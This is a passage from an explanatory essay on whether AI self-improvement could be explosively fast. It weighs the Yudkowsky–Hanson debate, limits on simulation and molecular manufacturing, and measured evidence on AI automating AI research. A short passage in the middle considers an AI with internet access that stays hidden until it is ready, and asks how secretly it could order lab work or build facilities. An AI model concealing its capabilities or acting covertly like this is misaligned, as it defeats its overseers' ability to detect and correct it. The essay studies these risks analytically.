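Simulating matter exactly also takes an enormous amount of computation. A general quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, needs 2^n numbers. That is about 10^15 for 50 particles. For 300 it is about 2 × 10^90, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no improvement in ordinary computers will make such a calculation possible.

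Chemists use approximations instead, which work very well for some materials and badly for others. In the 2023 essay "Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons", the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued that these methods can get basic properties of a solid wrong, and that researchers often can't tell how wrong without measuring a real sample. He concluded that even a very intelligent AI would need laboratory tests to develop new technology.

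The argument is convincing about exact simulation, but an AI could get around some of the problem. It could learn better approximations from data, or use quantum computers if they become good enough. It could also choose designs that are easy to predict. Bridge builders leave a margin of safety for what they don't know instead of simulating every atom of steel. But a margin helps only if you know roughly how large your errors might be, and with a new kind of machine, engineers usually learn that by building one.

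### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Yudkowsky expected an AI to avoid relying on slow factories by using molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s. He proposed tiny machines, made of stiff materials such as diamond, that would hold molecules in exact positions and join them together. Such machines could build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves.

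Copying would make it fast. Suppose the first machine weighed a million-billionth of a gram and could copy itself in an hour. After seventy doublings, a little under three days, the machines would weigh about a tonne in total. They would need raw materials and a way to shed heat, so real growth would slow well before reaching industrial scale. But a technology even remotely like this would make the time it takes to build a chip plant irrelevant.

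Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, and some bacteria do it in twenty minutes. But cells use soft proteins in water, while Drexler's machines would be hard and dry. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes already join molecules precisely without them.

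In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become. It recommended experiments to find out, but few have followed. Scientists can move individual atoms across a surface with the tip of a microscope, but this is slow and works only under special conditions. In another 2023 essay, titotal reviewed the attempts to build with diamond as Drexler proposed and found that nobody had demonstrated even the basic steps needed for a working machine. He thought the research had nearly died out.

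This doesn't prove that molecular manufacturing is impossible, and a lack of progress when few people are trying is weak evidence about what a superhuman AI could do. But Yudkowsky's timetable also requires it to happen quickly. If each delivery of custom proteins takes seventy-two hours, the week he allowed has time for only two in sequence. The first proteins would have to work well enough to help build the next tools, with almost no chance to correct a mistake.

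If the route needed twenty rounds, each using tools from the one before, the deliveries alone would take sixty days. Protein designers have made great progress with AI, but they still commonly make and test many candidates to find the ones that work. An AI could order thousands of variants at once and get several chances in each round. It could also look for a faster laboratory. To finish in a week, it would have to know in advance how nearly everything would behave, in a field with hardly any experimental results to learn from.

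### Slower ability or slower effects?

FOOM could be fast even if laboratory work is slow. An AI that improves by finding better learning algorithms needs chips, electricity and data, but it doesn't need to grow cells or build a factory. It could conceivably become far better than people at mathematics, programming and AI research within a week, and then take months to make its first new machine.

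Chip supply can slow the growth of ability itself. If an AI found a thousandfold improvement in software and then could find no more, further gains would depend mostly on new hardware. At 2025's rate of growth, another thousandfold gain from more chips would take more than six years, unless the AI found a much faster way to build them.

Experiments can also limit how quickly an AI gains ability, if ability includes knowing which drugs are safe or how a new alloy behaves after ten years at sea. An AI can't acquire all of that knowledge by thinking. This delay matters more on Hanson's view that intelligence is an average over a great many tasks than it does given Yudkowsky's emphasis on general reasoning, because an AI that reasons well might be very dangerous even without this knowledge.

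An AI could affect the world in some ways without waiting for new technology. With internet access, it can send messages, write software and pay people to do things, all at the speed of existing networks and the people who respond. A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" thought that even a six-month rise would give people no chance to react, because the AI would probably stay hidden until it was ready.

How well the AI could hide would depend on what it needed to build. A chip plant costs billions of dollars and employs thousands of people, so building one in secret would be very hard. A few orders to a laboratory would attract much less attention.

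## What has AI progress shown so far?

AI has improved quickly since the 2008 debate, but the published evidence doesn't show that its progress is self-sustaining yet. Companies have kept progress going by adding chips, data and researchers, and AI now does a growing share of the research. According to a rough estimate from September 2026, the resulting feedback is about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep speeding up on its own.

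### Who forecast better in 2008?

The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches the roughly 700 pages of the debate for predictions that can be tested against about fifteen years of events. It asks whether Yudkowsky's readers or Hanson's would have been more surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense that Hanson thought promising. Yudkowsky suggested testing Cyc by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless code, and he expected that it could then do almost nothing. Modern language models far outperform Cyc without using its database. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, which are working computer copies of scanned human brains. Hanson thought emulations slightly more likely to come first, but both men were so unsure of the dates that this is weak evidence.

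Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether AI projects could share their progress. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs of the same design would form their ideas in effectively different languages, and that an improvement to one project would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in earlier technologies, which would make sharing easier. Most leading AIs now use the transformer, and a better transformer helps with text, images and speech. People can sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their weights.

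The post also sides with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that, with the right software, a desktop computer from 2008 or perhaps even 1996 could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. That describes AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Graphics chips made it possible to train a much larger network in a week. For the next eight years, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months.

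The post concludes that Hanson did a little better, though a different weighting could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. That seems fair, but the points about sharing are mainly evidence against locality, and give little evidence about whether an AI would improve faster once it did its own research. Nobody has refuted the desktop estimate either, since it was about the best possible software. The estimate does suggest that Yudkowsky expected the next decade's progress to come from the wrong source.

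In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster, and much earlier, than his arguments against Hanson had suggested. He took this as a reason to expect more surprises, because events can be more extreme than the part of a forecast he feels sure about. He also allowed that longer training alone might make an AI much more capable before any self-improvement began.

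Large training runs at several competing companies don't fit Yudkowsky's or Hanson's expectations well. Yudkowsky talked about "a brain in a box in a basement", but the leading AIs need data centres, investors and customers, and rivals soon copy much of what works. Hanson was right to stress computing power and huge amounts of content, but he expected the overall design to matter little. A single design, trained mostly to predict text, proved useful for programming, translation and mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of general ability.

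### Fast progress at a steady rate

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. The best score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024, it has risen by about 14 points a year.

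Even a steady climb on this index is very fast progress. Fifteen points is roughly what a company would gain by using ten times as much computing power with unchanged methods. But if AI research were accelerating itself, the yearly gain should be growing, and two years of data show little sign of that. The speed-up of 2024 probably didn't come from AI doing research, since AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025.

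METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and three and a half hours for GPT-5. It reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every six and a half months since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which cut some recent figures by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

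In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could establish only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, so the measure stopped working just as AI was taking over more of the research. If the horizon had begun doubling every month that summer, METR's tasks couldn't have shown it.

### How much of the research does AI do?

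Most of the figures on AI progress come from the companies that sell the AI. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic based both of those research figures on ratings by its own models. OpenAI says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

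None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, a 100-day project would take 74 days, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

Anthropic's September 2026 report found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from the same month, technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted the results on real research tasks at OpenAI as flat. AI can do much more of a company's work without the company getting its next model out much sooner.

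Employees give higher estimates of how much AI helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, and another in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The paper says the fourfold figure is probably too high. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 study by METR found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

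Outsiders can't check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Academic papers don't supply the missing evidence, since Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed cover limited kinds of improvement in which a person still checks the results.

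Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AIs that are best at coding and research for their own use. If so, public test scores could lag further behind the abilities of the models doing the research.

### Six days on an open question

AI can already beat skilled people at some research tasks with a clear score, such as making a small model train faster. But researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing, what would count as an answer, and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public.

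One question was what personalities language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

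They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing broken computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed mainly at judgement. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but chose one after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and each spent less than half of its budget for using the models. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and those reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have changed the research.

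This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace a whole research team in mid-2026, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that one model or its software caused them. Stronger models have come out since.

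Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open questions like these. If most of it comes from raising a measurable score, AI could speed it up a lot without learning to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The AI reviewers' comments also suggest a possible way to improve the agents, since a company could train them to satisfy a reliable reviewer. But both papers were poor, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

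### Is the feedback strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, estimates the strength of the whole feedback loop, in which better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which then helps improve the algorithms further. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even when a company adds no more people or chips.

The strength is the product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. With the paper's values, the calculation is

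return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability

= 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Progress keeps speeding up by itself only if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which companies add researchers and chips. A 2024 study found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell to a third each year, which means algorithms became three times as efficient. Staff numbers and the supply of chips also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, each time algorithms become twice as efficient, a company has to double its research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

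The paper estimates the effect of algorithms on ability from past models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Doubling the computing power used in training has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and the paper assumes that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect. The figure of 6.5 is the gain in points from a 2.7-fold increase, the natural unit for this calculation.

The effect of ability on research is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9 per cent:

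1.09^16 ≈ 4

In one round of the loop, algorithms become twice as efficient, which adds 4.5 points of ability. Each point makes staff 9 per cent more productive, so research effort rises by about half. But effort must double to keep up the pace, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. To avoid that slowdown without them, each point would have to add about 15 per cent. Over 16 points, that would have made staff roughly ten times as productive, rather than four times.

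Small changes in the inputs can put the answer on either side of the threshold.

| Assumption | Return to research | Effect of one point of ability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 1 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 2.1 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |

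The tenfold rate comes from a 2026 estimate that covers more kinds of improvement than the threefold one. It would push the product above 1 if research inputs were still only tripling. But inputs may now be growing faster, which would bring the return to research back down. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

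The fourfold gain in productivity is also uncertain. It comes from users' own estimates of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point rise is for Opus 4.8. It also describes only help with human work. Research needs chips too, so making every researcher four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold. These problems mostly suggest that the true product is below 0.6.

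But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is probably rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of choices made by Claude and by human researchers, in which Claude's choice was better 50 per cent of the time with the models of 2025 and 64 per cent with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The newest models could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is below it.

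Passing the threshold wouldn't by itself mean a FOOM, since progress could stay slow for years if the product were only just above 1. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which is already being used to buy more chips. But that loop depends on construction, which is too slow to contribute much to a rise in AI capability over weeks.

### Better at what?

Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow ability, meaning skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI might therefore become superhuman at making models train faster and score higher on tests while remaining mediocre at running a company or planning a medical trial. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term because a computer can check much of the work.

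This could lead to a FOOM in Yudkowsky's sense, though it would not be one itself. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn from very few examples while in use, and could then pick up the skills it lacked.

A narrow acceleration could end quickly. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power to generate practice problems and half to adjust the model's weights, and AI can reduce only the first half. If generating the problems takes a tenth as much computing power, the total falls to 55 per cent of the original. If it takes none, the total is still 50 per cent. The paper calls this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Another growth spurt could end because little room for improvement remains. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's full capacity can at most double in speed.

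METR looked at a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People, however, kept finding improvements at a cost of around $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed.

Algorithms may also depend on chips more than the simple calculation assumes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the recent progress in algorithms helps large training runs far more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until the company had more chips, so a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would stall. Cunningham and his co-authors reasonably reply that companies may have found such algorithms because they kept making their runs larger, and that an AI stuck with the same chips would look for a different kind.

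### A threshold nobody has reached

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good's essay there was still no example of sustained self-improvement. In experiments, gains had levelled off after a cycle or two. He rejected the reply that AI hadn't yet reached the necessary threshold, because models had improved smoothly as companies added computing power.

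Scaling curves can't settle whether AI self-improvement would be very rapid. They show how much better models get at predicting text when people give them more computing power and data, and they could stay smooth until models took over the research. Similarly, the reaction in Fermi's reactor leveled off after every pull of the control rod except the last, when it kept growing.

El Louadi also pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose about fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Epoch AI's index, which combines harder and easier tests, shows no similar slowdown.

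Yudkowsky's claim is hard to test for the same reason. In 2021 he was confident only that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would take off, if it could think fast, read its own code and try out changes on copies of itself. He thought a less capable AI might also take off, but the less capable it was, the less sure he was. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were far below von Neumann's level as researchers, so both Yudkowsky and his critics would have predicted that they wouldn't take off.

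According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), Chan and 21 colleagues think an intelligence explosion has not begun but that the newest AI systems are probably approaching the turning point. Their paper, published on 28 September 2026, cites projections in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All 22 wrote in a personal capacity.

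They also say that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the process, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. Their warning is compatible with the estimate of 0.6, because that estimate describes the loop while people still do much of the research, whereas their forecast starts from full automation. At the tenfold speed-up they calculate, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks and twenty years' worth about two years. That would fit the slower FOOM that Yudkowsky was willing to accept, but not his "weeks or hours".

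The names on the paper show that many respected researchers take the possibility seriously, but they add little independent evidence because the paper relies on the same company-reported numbers as everyone else. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic essay that published some of those numbers.

Forecasts also vary a lot with the question. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In 2025 METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with strong forecasting records. Clark's estimate and these lower ones could both be right, because an AI might build its successor alone but take as long as people do now.

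Better measurements could narrow the disagreement before anyone reaches the threshold. If companies tested how much each new model speeds up their research, outsiders could see whether the effect of a point of ability was rising gradually from 9 per cent towards 15 or had jumped past 15. A gradual rise over several models would support Christiano's view that people will see weaker versions of the loop first, while a jump from one model to the next would support Yudkowsky's. Cunningham and his co-authors ask companies for this kind of data, but there is almost none so far.
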